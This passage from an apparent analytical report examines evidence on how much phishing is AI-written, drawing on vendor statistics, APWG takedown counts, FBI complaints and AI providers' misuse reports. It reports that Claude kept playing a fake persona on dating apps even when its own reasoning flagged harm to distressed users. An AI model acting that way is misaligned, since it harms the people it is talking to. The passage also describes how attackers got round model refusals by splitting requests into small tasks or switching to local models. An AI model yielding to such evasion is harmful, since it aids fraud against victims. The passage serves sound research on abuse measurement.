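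The paper received favourable coverage at first. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote in September that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont then dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that companies investigating real break-ins still mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He also objected that the paper labelled nearly every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and that Safe Security sold an AI product.

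MIT Sloan withdrew the paper later that year. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that it announced a revised version.

If the paper classed a group as an AI user, it counted all of that group's attacks as AI-driven, even if the group had used AI only once or never. One mistake about a prolific group could therefore miscount many attacks. A phishing study that classified emails by attacker would have the same weakness.

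Beaumont could challenge the ransomware paper because it named the groups and cited sources for its claims about them. KnowBe4 gives critics much less to test, though the ransomware figure has no bearing on whether KnowBe4's 82.6% is right.

### What can be said for vendors' figures

A commercial interest doesn't make a figure wrong, and vendors' figures are worth considering because vendors hold almost all the large, recent collections of malicious email. Even the large academic studies have used mail from Barracuda or APWG.

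Vendors also have good reasons to keep the emails private. The emails contain customers' personal and business information, and a full list of the signs that a filter looks for would help attackers avoid it. Microsoft says its privacy commitments limit how it presents data. But a vendor could publish its definition of AI use, its sample size and its error rate without exposing anyone's mail or helping attackers.

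Some vendors have published figures that seem unhelpful to sales. Hoxhunt's figure for 2024 was a small fraction of KnowBe4's. Hoxhunt would probably have used a wider definition if it simply wanted to publish the most frightening number. But a company that sells training can also do well by telling customers that familiar scams still get through, and Hoxhunt did publicise the December 2025 jump in its own figure.

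Joint work with universities partly addresses the problem of commercial interests. Hao and colleagues' study of Barracuda's mail went through peer review. Reviewers can judge whether a study's method makes sense, but they usually can't rerun it, and they can't tell what Barracuda's filter missed. The ransomware paper was also a joint project, but it was a working paper, which researchers normally circulate before peer review.

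People outside the security industry have incentives too. Academics need to show that their topic matters, which may be why their papers so often open with vendor statistics. Journalists need headlines, and the AI companies that report on misuse of their own products have reputations to protect.

### Questions for reading a threat report

A reader can learn a lot about a figure by asking a few questions. The table applies these questions to the two most widely repeated claims, as most people encounter them.

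| Question | "AI-supported phishing is over 80% of social engineering worldwide" | "AI phishing gets 54% clicks, against 12%" |
|---|---|---|
| Who first measured it? | KnowBe4, using its own filtering product | Academics, in an experiment |
| Which messages or people did they examine? | Phishing emails that the product saw between September 2024 and February 2025 | 101 volunteers, mostly from universities |
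| What counted as AI? | "Some use of AI", without a fuller definition | Emails that a model wrote from a profile compiled by AI |
| Could an outsider check the method? | No | Largely, since the researchers published the design |
| What is the comparison? | None | A generic email, with the equally successful human experts left out |
| Is it a measure of prevalence? | Yes, but only of loosely defined AI use in one company's data | No |
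| Who benefits from repeating it? | KnowBe4 and other sellers of filters and training | Microsoft, Kaseya and other sellers of email security |

The first question often takes the most work to answer. ENISA's readers have to go from the summary to a footnote eight pages later, and Microsoft's have to notice a reference attached to a different claim. In ITPro's account of Kaseya's report, the only source given for the 83% is "industry research", so readers can't answer any of the questions about how it was measured.

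## Takedown records, phishing pages and complaints to police

Takedown teams and police forces keep their own large records of phishing. Few of the people who compile them are trying to measure AI use, so the totals don't depend on the loose definitions behind many vendors' percentages. For the same reason, the records seldom show who or what made a page or wrote a message.

### From a report to a removed page

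A takedown usually starts when someone forwards a suspicious email or submits a link. An analyst or an automated system then opens the page to check that it is fraudulent. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022), coders looked for fields that asked for passwords, email addresses or social security numbers. If a site had none but started a download, they ran the file through VirusTotal and counted it as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it. Browser makers and antivirus vendors block the confirmed address, and the host, registrar or platform removes the page. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* gives a median takedown time of 33 minutes.

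The surviving details are mostly technical. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, for example, combines reported links with data on domain registration, IP addresses and routing. APWG also records which brand the page imitated. Some teams save the page's code, but they must do so before the page disappears. The records rarely include the message that led victims to the page. APWG does collect emails, including the 2.9 million that Park and colleagues studied, but it doesn't use their content when it counts sites.

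### What APWG counts

APWG defines an attack as a unique phishing site. It reduces the links in reported emails to their base addresses and counts each address once, because criminals may advertise one site through thousands of customised links. It counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1% from the first quarter. June had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023.

| Quarter | Phishing sites counted by APWG |
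|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| Q2 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| Q3 2023 | 999,956 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 |

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* provides the 2023 counts. The count reached a record in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release, then fell 38% over the next two quarters while chatbot use grew. The fall makes chatbots a less likely explanation for the record than its timing alone would suggest.

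Later counts don't follow the vendors' AI figures either. APWG (2026) reported 3.8 million attacks in 2025, barely more than the 3.76 million in 2024. APWG's count fell by 4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Hoxhunt's AI share jumped. The two findings would be consistent if attackers had replaced old templates with AI-assisted ones.

Phishing volume also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to language models. According to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025*, criminals had registered 77% of phishing domains themselves, and had bought 37% of all phishing domains through bulk registration services. Targets change quickly too. Crane Authentication, a company that supplies data to APWG, found that telecoms companies were the target of 33% of phishing in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.2% in the second. The Cybercrime Information Center collected 43% more phishing reports in May to July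 2026 than in the three months before, but the total doesn't show how much of the increase came from more phishing and how much from more reporting.

### Traces of a model in a page

Because the totals don't help, analysts look for signs of AI in the pages themselves. The most convincing sign is chatbot text addressed to the attacker. IT-Online reports that analysts at the security company Kaspersky found phrases such as "As an AI language model" in a sample of phishing and scam pages. On pages aimed at customers of two cryptocurrency services, Exodus and Gemini (unrelated to Google's model), the attackers had published the model's refusal to give detailed login instructions. Netcraft also used leftover prompt text to confirm AI involvement in a long-running campaign against cryptocurrency holders.

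A human author is unlikely to write such a phrase by accident, so analysts who count pages containing one will wrongly label few pages as AI-written. However, they will find only the pages whose creators failed to notice and remove the phrase. Nobody knows what share of AI-written pages contain one, so the total is uncertain. Finding 200 such pages would imply 10,000 AI-written pages if the share were one in 50, but 100,000 if it were one in 500.

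It is harder to tell from code whether a language model wrote a phishing page. Models tend to write tidy code with many comments and a similar structure from one page to the next, but phishing kits also produce near-identical pages. A thousand pages with almost the same code could therefore come from a thousand customers of one kit seller.

In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific signs that a model wrote a page. They had 14 language models imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, and compared the results with 64 real phishing kits aimed at the same brands. The models copied the look of buttons faithfully but often left out fonts and line spacing in forms. Their pages showed the brand name almost as often as the kits did (84.4% against 90.6%) but the logo less than half as often (18.2% against 42.2%).

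A missing logo is weak evidence that a model made any one page. The logo was missing from 81.8% of the model-made pages and 57.8% of the kits, so a missing logo is only 1.4 times as likely on a model-made page as in a kit. An analyst who initially estimated that 10% of pages were model-made would raise that to about 14% for a page without a logo. The kits date from July 2021 to March 2025, and a model may have helped write some of the later ones.

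The study is better evidence of what attackers could do. Ji and colleagues ran each page to see whether it would capture and store a victim's password. Of the model-made pages that displayed properly, 38.7% did so, compared with 57.8% of the kits, but the rates for the three best models ranged from 70.9% to 89.7%. Nobody edited the code by hand, so an attacker who cannot program could have got the same results.

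### Microsoft's August 2025 campaign

The best-documented attempt to attribute attack code to a model concerns an email attachment. On 18 August 2025 Microsoft detected a phishing campaign sent from a small business's hijacked email account. The attacker addressed each email to the account itself and hid the real targets in the blind-copy field. The message looked like a file-sharing notice. Its attachment was named to look like a six-page PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts.

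The script sent anyone who opened the file to a web page with a CAPTCHA, a test to check that the visitor is human. Microsoft thinks a fake login page would very likely have come next, but it had blocked the campaign and saw only the first page.

The attacker had disguised the script as harmless business data. The file began with code for a business dashboard, including chart bars and month labels, all of it transparent. Further down was a long string of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares". The script translated sequences of these words into characters to rebuild the malicious instructions.

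Microsoft's analysts suspected from this method that the attacker had used AI, and they asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant for security work, to assess the file. It judged the code highly likely to be synthetic and gave five reasons:

- long descriptive names for functions, each ending in random characters
- a highly modular, over-engineered structure
- wordy, generic comments in formal business language
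- thorough but formulaic methods of concealment
- an XML declaration and a wrapper around the script, both technically correct and both unnecessary

Most of these signs have other explanations. Programs that disguise code automatically also add random characters to names and scramble data in several regular steps, and drawing software routinely puts an XML declaration at the top of an SVG file. The comments look like the strongest sign, because someone hiding malicious code has little reason to explain it, but they may have been part of the disguise. They describe a "business intelligence data processor", which suits the fake dashboard.

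The bigger weakness is the reliance on the AI tool's judgment. Microsoft did not give an error rate for Security Copilot on this task, or describe testing it on similar files that people were known to have written. The analysts also told it what they suspected before it answered, and language models tend to agree with suggestions. Microsoft said the campaign "likely" used AI-generated code. That seems about right, since the five signs together are more persuasive than any one of them but do not prove that AI was used.

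All the evidence concerns the attachment's code, and a model may have had no part in the short notice that the victims read. Even if Microsoft is right, then, the email is not LLM-written phishing in the narrow sense, and in the invented mailbox from the first section it would count only under "any use of AI". Microsoft also picked the campaign because it was odd, and called it limited, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers use models this way. Microsoft's filters caught the emails through signs such as the self-addressed message, the misleading file name and a web domain already linked to phishing, none of which depended on whether a model wrote the code.

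### Pages made with AI site builders

An AI site builder turns a written request into a working website and usually hosts it too, often at an address that includes the builder's name. Analysts can count these addresses.

In July 2025 Okta (2025), which makes login software, reported that criminals had used v0, Vercel's generative AI website builder, to copy several brands' sign-in pages. Okta's own researchers did the same. An Okta executive told Axios that the company had not previously seen criminals build phishing infrastructure with generative AI (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025).

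| Source | What it counted | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2024 data | Domains a day with AI-generated text on fraudulent sites | 165 in early January, 450 in late July | None |
| Netcraft, one builder | Reports a month | Under 250 in January 2025, over 4,000 in October 2025 | None |
| Netcraft, another platform | Attacks a month using AI-based tools | About 10 a year earlier, over 1,500 in March 2026 | None |
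| Proofpoint | Links a month to sites on the builder Lovable, detected as threats in email | Tens of thousands since February 2025 | None |
| Unit 42 | AI services misused for phishing, by type | Website generators 40.4%, writing assistants 29.6%, chatbots 10.5% | Misused AI services only |

The Lovable figure comes from Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing* gives it as "hundreds of thousands", ten times as many. Without a denominator, readers cannot easily notice that one of the figures must be wrong.

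APWG counted an average of about 284,000 phishing sites a month in the last quarter of 2025. If each of the 4,000 reports Netcraft described for October had concerned a different site, that one builder would have accounted for about 1.4% of the average monthly total. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the two organisations count differently and several people may report the same site, and it covers only one builder.

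Counts of phishing sites on AI website builders miss a good deal of AI-made phishing. Lovable's paying customers can use their own domain and remove the "Edit with Lovable" badge, and Luke Wood of Netcraft says that an AI-made site without the builder's address can look like any other. An attacker can also ask an ordinary chatbot for the code and host it elsewhere. If builders police their platforms better, the counts may fall because attackers have moved elsewhere rather than stopped. Lovable says that in July 2025 it began checking requests as users type them and scanning published sites every day.

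They can also include pages that no model made. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers using writing-assistant platforms to host simple phishing pages with no clear sign of AI. The 29.6% in the table is therefore not the share of criminals who write lures with AI. Phishers were already making heavy use of website builders in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, because the builders were free and required no coding. Several of these builders have since added AI features, so an address on one of them is weak evidence by itself that a model made the page. An address on Lovable, where people make sites by describing them, is much stronger evidence.

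Even on Lovable, the AI-made page may be a minor part of the attack. In February 2025 Proofpoint saw a campaign that sent more than 5,000 organisations hundreds of thousands of emails with links to Lovable pages. Those pages showed a simple maths puzzle. Victims who solved it went on to a fake Microsoft login page that stole their passwords. Tycoon, an existing phishing service that criminals rent, ran the login page.

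The growth in the table is still hard to attribute to rising legitimate use of AI services alone. Unit 42 saw that use more than double within six months, but reports about Netcraft's first builder rose about 16-fold in nine months. In the 2024 data, however, Netcraft linked July's spike to one attacker, so the increase is weak evidence of how many criminals had started using AI.

Proofpoint wrote in 2025 that LLM-generated emails and scripts had so far had little impact, while AI site builders were lowering the barrier for criminals. It was judging impact and did not estimate how many emails were written with LLMs.

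### What victims tell the police

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers the 1,008,597 complaints that its Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, this was the first edition to report these complaints separately, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

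| Crime type | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, even if the complaint doesn't say that the criminal used AI. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a phishing campaign, found in May 2026, that had a ChatGPT theme and led to pages asking for credit card details. A victim who described that email to the police would mention AI even if a person had written every word of it. The FBI's phishing category also includes phone calls and text messages, so some of the 803 phishing complaints labeled "AI Related" may be about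 cloned voices.

The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints it lists add up to 13,496, which leaves 8,868 unaccounted for. The listed types for all complaints likewise add up to only 768,452 of about a million, so the FBI apparently left many complaints without a listed type. Even if all 8,868 were about phishing, only about 5% of phishing complaints would mention AI.

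Undercounting is the larger problem. Victims see only the finished message, and a fluent email from a language model looks much like one from a person. If a criminal used a model to translate a draft or correct its grammar, the victim couldn't tell from the text. Victims of a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video may at least find out later that the relative never called or the celebrity never made the recording. This probably explains part of the difference between phishing and investment fraud, where the FBI describes criminals using AI-generated videos and voices.

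Hao and colleagues' study of Barracuda's mail gives an idea of how often victims miss the use of LLMs. If at least 14% of the BEC emails behind the FBI's complaints were LLM-written, as in that study, there would be about 3,470 such cases. Only 135 BEC complaints mention AI for any reason, about 4% of that number. The two sets of emails differ, and successful fraud may use models more or less often than fraud that a filter catches, but the difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

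The FBI agrees that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved in scams, but its argument is weak. The FBI infers this from the gap between the $632 million in losses from investment complaints that mention AI and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. The same gap would appear if criminals had not used AI in most of those scams.

The average reported loss was about $12,800 in phishing complaints that mentioned AI, compared with about $1,100 in all phishing complaints. AI may make phishing more profitable, but people who lose a lot of money may also write longer complaints and think harder about how the fraud worked, which would make them more likely to mention AI. Only 803 phishing complaints mentioned AI, so a few very large losses could also have raised the average.

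Chen and colleagues wrote that phishing involving LLMs was associated with over $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025. The number almost certainly comes from the FBI, which lists $10,283,732 in losses for phishing complaints that refer to AI. The FBI did not say that the criminals had used language models in any of these cases.

The leftover phrases and builder addresses prove that criminals use models to make phishing pages, and they support an estimate of at least a few thousand such pages a month by late 2025. Police complaints don't support a similar minimum for emails, because even the 803 phishing complaints that mention AI may include fake ChatGPT offers and phone calls.

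## Evidence from the attackers' side

Detectors, filters and takedown teams start from a finished message or page, while a company that runs a chatbot can see an attacker use it to write one. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude for a fake invoice, the provider receives the user's prompt, the model's answer and some details about the account, so it doesn't need a detector to know that a model wrote the invoice.

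Prompts also show how much the model contributed, which finished text rarely does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover the losses of fraud victims. Its members used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets, and sometimes asked for replies in "American English". A researcher with only the fluent English messages couldn't tell whether a model had translated the scammers' words or invented them.

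### What providers cannot see

A model provider usually can't see what happens to a phishing message after the user copies it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company linked one ChatGPT account to real phishing because the account's email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such a match requires an attacker careless enough to reuse an address and someone outside OpenAI who has recorded it. More often, OpenAI has only the scammers' own words. Members of a second Cambodian network entered details suggesting that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim.

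The gap is narrower when attackers use AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI workflows registered domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. A provider can see much more of an attack like that than the writing. Anthropic reported finding more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, but did not publish the number of emails.

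Model providers can't see requests sent to competitors or to open-weight models that attackers have downloaded. OpenAI called itself "only one part of the world of AI" in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. By October it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several companies' models.

After a refusal, an attacker can also continue the work where the model's provider can't see it. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Status reports that the user edited with ChatGPT suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help and that the wider effort used locally run models. This was propaganda rather than phishing, but a phisher has the same options after a refusal.

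Even a prompt that reaches the provider may look innocent. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps that claimed to have only human members. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Likewise, a phisher who asks for a message reminding people to renew an expiring password is making the same request as many honest IT departments. Another attacker in Anthropic's report wanted fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the attacker split the job into small web development tasks.

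The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. The dating-app studio had many throwaway accounts. Conversely, Anthropic found in 2025 that someone had set up a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers, so a single Anthropic customer could represent many criminals.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of such records comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they knew enough about to describe the activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Anthropic banned more accounts over the same period but has not said how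 many.

The team summarized what each account's user had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

| Technique | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
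| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Phishing | Not published |

Guru and colleagues list the techniques in the first four rows as the most common, so phishing's share is presumably below 54.9%. They write that high-risk and low-risk attackers used spear phishing at about the same rate, but they don't give the rate.

The only figure they published on phishing is an 8.6% fall between the first and second halves of the period. They don't say whether this fall is relative or in percentage points. If 40% of accounts had used phishing in the first half, the second-half figure would be about 37% with a relative fall and 31% with a percentage-point fall. If they counted occurrences instead, the change would also depend on how many accounts were in each half, which they did not publish.

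Guru and colleagues read the decrease in phishing as part of a slight shift from preparing attacks towards working inside victims' networks. Over the same period, searching for accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and developing capabilities fell by 12%. But the change may come from better detection by Anthropic rather than from the attackers. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to a rise in the risk scores they gave to accounts. If investigators became better at catching people who break into networks, phishing would make up a smaller part of the records even if phishers used Claude as much as before.

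Hoxhunt's figures moved the other way over part of the same period. In December 2025, which falls in the second half of Anthropic's year, the share of reported phishing emails with visible signs of AI jumped from 4% to 56%. Both results can be right. If a popular phishing kit caused the jump, its developer would add at most one account to Anthropic's records.

These accounts can't support even a rough estimate of the share of phishing written with LLMs, because they all belong to people who used a model. An estimate would also have to count phishers who wrote their own lures, and the set excludes them by design.

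The selection also makes the 832 accounts much better evidence about hackers who sometimes phish than about people who phish for a living. Eighty per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques. A fraudster who occasionally uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of an invoice email would leave only one or two techniques in the records, and may well have been left out for lack of detail. Anthropic's September 2026 report also treats scams and fraud separately from cyber operations, so many people who use Claude to write to victims probably never entered the pool.

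### Verizon's 44%

Anthropic had already given Verizon eleven months of the same data, covering 793 attackers from March 2025 to February 2026. Verizon analyses this data in a chapter of its latest breach report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026). Because both analyses use Anthropic's records, Verizon's numbers don't independently confirm Anthropic's.

Verizon sorted initial access techniques, which attackers use to get into a victim's systems, into its own categories. Of 837 AI-assisted observations, 44% were phishing and 32% were attacks on software vulnerabilities.

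The 44% is the share of AI-assisted break-in techniques that were phishing, not the share of phishing that was AI-assisted, which is what a prevalence study would measure. The dataset would contain the same number of phishing observations, about 368, however much phishing there was outside it. The table uses invented totals and assumes, for simplicity, that these 368 were the only AI-assisted phishing operations in the world.

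| All phishing operations (invented) | AI-assisted | AI-assisted share of phishing | Phishing's share of AI-assisted break-in techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 368 | 74% | 44% |
| 3,680 | 368 | 10% | 44% |
| 368,000 | 368 | 0.1% | 44% |

Verizon's figure can be used to estimate the number that Guru and colleagues left out. If the data count each technique once per attacker, as the average of 17 per account suggests, then at most 368 of the 793 attackers, or 46%, used Claude for phishing. The share is probably lower because ATT&CK has separate entries for phishing with links, with attachments and through other services, and one attacker could be counted under several of them. If each phisher were counted twice on average, about 23% of the attackers would have used Claude for phishing.

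Verizon counted among these attackers both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had it carry the technique out. Someone who used it to build a fake login page or a program for sending emails could therefore count as a phisher even if no model wrote the phishing message.

Phishing is much more prominent in these records than among successful break-ins. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), attackers got in by phishing in 16% of breaches, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful. It thinks models can help less experienced groups write decent English, but that this might not be enough to fool more people. It also notes that its data exclude fraud against individuals, where AI could have helped more.

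Another explanation is that attackers can easily ask a model for a hundred phishing emails and never send them, so requests should outnumber break-ins for any technique that a model makes easy. The two datasets also cover different periods. Verizon's breach data end in November 2025, three months before Anthropic's, so they don't cover the winter when Hoxhunt saw its jump.

Google's records of break-ins don't show a surge either. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), email phishing accounted for only 6% of intrusions in 2025. The company attributes this to better automated defences and says attackers have moved to voice calls. Like Verizon's share of breaches, this figure doesn't show how many of the emails a model wrote.

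Verizon's chapter has already been misquoted in *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, Decarne's post for the email-security company Mimecast. The post correctly gives phishing's share of AI-assisted initial access as 44%, but it credits Anthropic with the finding that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. That finding comes from Verizon's previous report and from a different partner, which examined emails. Anthropic's data cover what people typed into Claude. A reader of the post would think that one company had measured both the prompts and the emails that reached inboxes, which nobody has done.

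### The published cases

Most of what AI companies publish about fraud describes individual cases. These are better evidence of how criminals use models than of how many criminals use them, and few involve email.

In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, a network used ChatGPT in many parts of one scam. It wrote advertisements for a fake dating agency with ChatGPT and paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent targets to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated accounts continued the conversation. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how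 much they could take from each victim.

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned another group of accounts, very likely based in Poipet, a Cambodian border town. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams among the group's activities. According to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), the investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers had used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft internal notices, and some of what they generated concerned human trafficking and forced criminal work. OpenAI doesn't know how much the victims lost in total.

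That tip helps show how much providers catch by themselves. WhatsApp encrypts its users' chats, so it normally sees only how accounts behave and the messages users report. OpenAI could see what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, but not what their accounts were doing on WhatsApp. Both companies were needed to uncover the network, and a scam that neither found suspicious would not appear in any report.

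| Case | Main uses of models | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Date Bait (OpenAI, February 2026) | Advertisements, chat with victims, translation, status reports | One group of accounts and one business customer; likely hundreds of victims a month |
| Fake law firms (OpenAI, February 2026) | Translation, outreach messages, forged documents | At least six fake firms; number of accounts not given |
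| Poipet (IT之家, August 2026) | False identities, translation, internal notices | No number of accounts or total losses |
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | Whole conversations with users | More than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Russian espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | Running the phishing operation from domains to sending | More than 20 target organisations; number of emails not given |

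Only the dating-app case includes a count of messages. The count averages about 94 messages per person over two weeks, and the total is not far below the 2.9 million emails that Park and colleagues analysed from a year of reports to APWG. The messages tricked people into spending money, so they arguably meet the broad definition of phishing, but a detector study of email would miss all of them. Including chat could greatly raise the LLM-written share of phishing, because a few automated operations can produce millions of messages, though the share of criminals using models might hardly change.

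By contrast, the group in the espionage case chose its targets carefully and probably sent few emails compared with a spammer. Even if AI handled every stage of its phishing, any count of emails would barely change.

OpenAI concluded from its cases that AI-written content alone doesn't seem to decide whether an operation succeeds. In the Date Bait case, it thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. This fits the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which an email written by people for a well-chosen audience did as well as personalised emails from a model.

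### What providers gain from publishing

AI companies want to show that they are watching for misuse, and their reports help them do this because each case ends with a ban. The reports can't include operations the company never noticed, so they don't show how much AI-assisted fraud goes undetected. Anthropic says it chooses cases for their novelty, and wrote that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse". A reader who treats them as a representative sample would overestimate how sophisticated AI-assisted fraud usually is.

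Companies also have reasons to present misuse as limited. Anthropic stressed that only one of the cases it reported involved its most powerful classes of model, and in that case a rival had copied a model's abilities. OpenAI often emphasises that criminals fit its models into methods they already used. That may well be true, and Hao and colleagues reached a similar view from the text of malicious emails, but a company would also want regulators to believe it.

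MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This ratio overstates protective use relative to scamming, because people who ask whether a message is a scam are easy to count, while scammers often hide their purpose and OpenAI can count only those it recognises.

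The statistic is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI referred to millions of scam-checking conversations a month. If that means at least two million, and the ratio compares conversations with conversations, then people used ChatGPT to run scams in at least 670,000 conversations a month. OpenAI did not publish this estimate, and neither figure is specific to phishing, but the estimate suggests far more activity than a handful of case studies would.

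Some disclosures are more believable because they make the company look bad. Anthropic reported that Claude stayed in character on the dating apps even when users revealed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it still replied as the fake person.

AI providers have information about AI-assisted fraud that nobody else has, and outsiders can't check it. Companies can't simply release the records, because much of what people type into a chatbot is private. Much of the email that security vendors collect is private too, but university researchers were at least able to analyse Barracuda's archive. Verizon's analysts worked from techniques that Anthropic had already classified, so they could not have caught a mistake in the classification.

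### What offenders say

Researchers can also read what criminals write to one another. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from underground forums and shares them with other academics. These posts can show what members want from a tool and what they complain about. They are a poor basis for estimating how much phishing is written with language models, since most members read without posting, and sellers advertise products that may not work.

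The security company Sophos examined four forums for *Cybercriminals Can't Agree on GPTs* (2023). Across two of them, it found only about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency in the same period. Many members were sceptical of models advertised for crime, and some suspected the sellers of cheating their customers.

This seems to clash with Barracuda's archive, where the LLM-written share of spam climbed throughout 2023. Part of the explanation may be who uses the forums. Their members often trade malware and stolen access, and a spammer who uses ChatGPT to reword an advertisement has little reason to discuss it there. The advice that Cloudflare found on forums, to write a draft in one's own language and let a model do the rest, would also leave traces in millions of emails even if only a few people ever posted it. And the models that forum members dismissed in 2023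 were much weaker than the ones criminals can use today.

Interviews reach people who never post on forums, including people forced by gangs to work in scam compounds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance scams that end in fake investments. They concluded that scam organisations already used language models widely, and estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over.

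That 87% could be misread in the same way as KnowBe4's 86%. It describes how much of the work could be automated, which doesn't mean that models write 87% of the messages. The interviewees were not a random sample of scam workers, because researchers can only interview people they can find who are willing to talk. Workers may also know only about the tools they use themselves. Someone who copies replies from a script might not know that a supervisor wrote it with a model.

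Still, the interviews and OpenAI's records come from very different methods, and both show scam operations routinely using models. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that likely came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and lists scripts, impersonation and translation among their uses of ChatGPT. Translation recurs in these records. Many of the gangs work in several languages, and a model can replace the bilingual staff they would otherwise need.

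If translation is as common among email phishers, the detector results are harder to interpret, because nobody has published a detector's sensitivity to phishing that a model translated from a criminal's draft. If detectors catch most translated lures, their counts include many emails whose ideas came entirely from people. If they miss them, the counts leave out what may be among the most common uses of models in fraud, and the estimate of at least 14% for BEC could be far below the share of those emails that passed through a model. The insiders' accounts make such an undercount more plausible, but they describe long conversations on messaging apps, and the people who send fake invoices to finance directors may be a different kind of criminal.

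## What a sound prevalence study would need

Hao and colleagues came closest to a sound measurement, but they studied mail that one company had caught, and their headline results leave out credential phishing. Researchers could do better with existing methods. The hard parts are finding emails of known authorship and persuading companies to share data.

### Definition, sample and period

Researchers should fix their definition of AI use before they see any results. A study of email text can only measure who wrote the text, so a workable definition is that a language model produced most of the words the recipient sees. This includes a lure that a model translated from a criminal's draft but excludes one that a model only proofread. In the invented mailbox from the first section, the share counted as AI-written would be between 8% and 30%, depending on how many of the 22 assisted emails a model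 had only polished. Researchers should count AI-built login pages separately.

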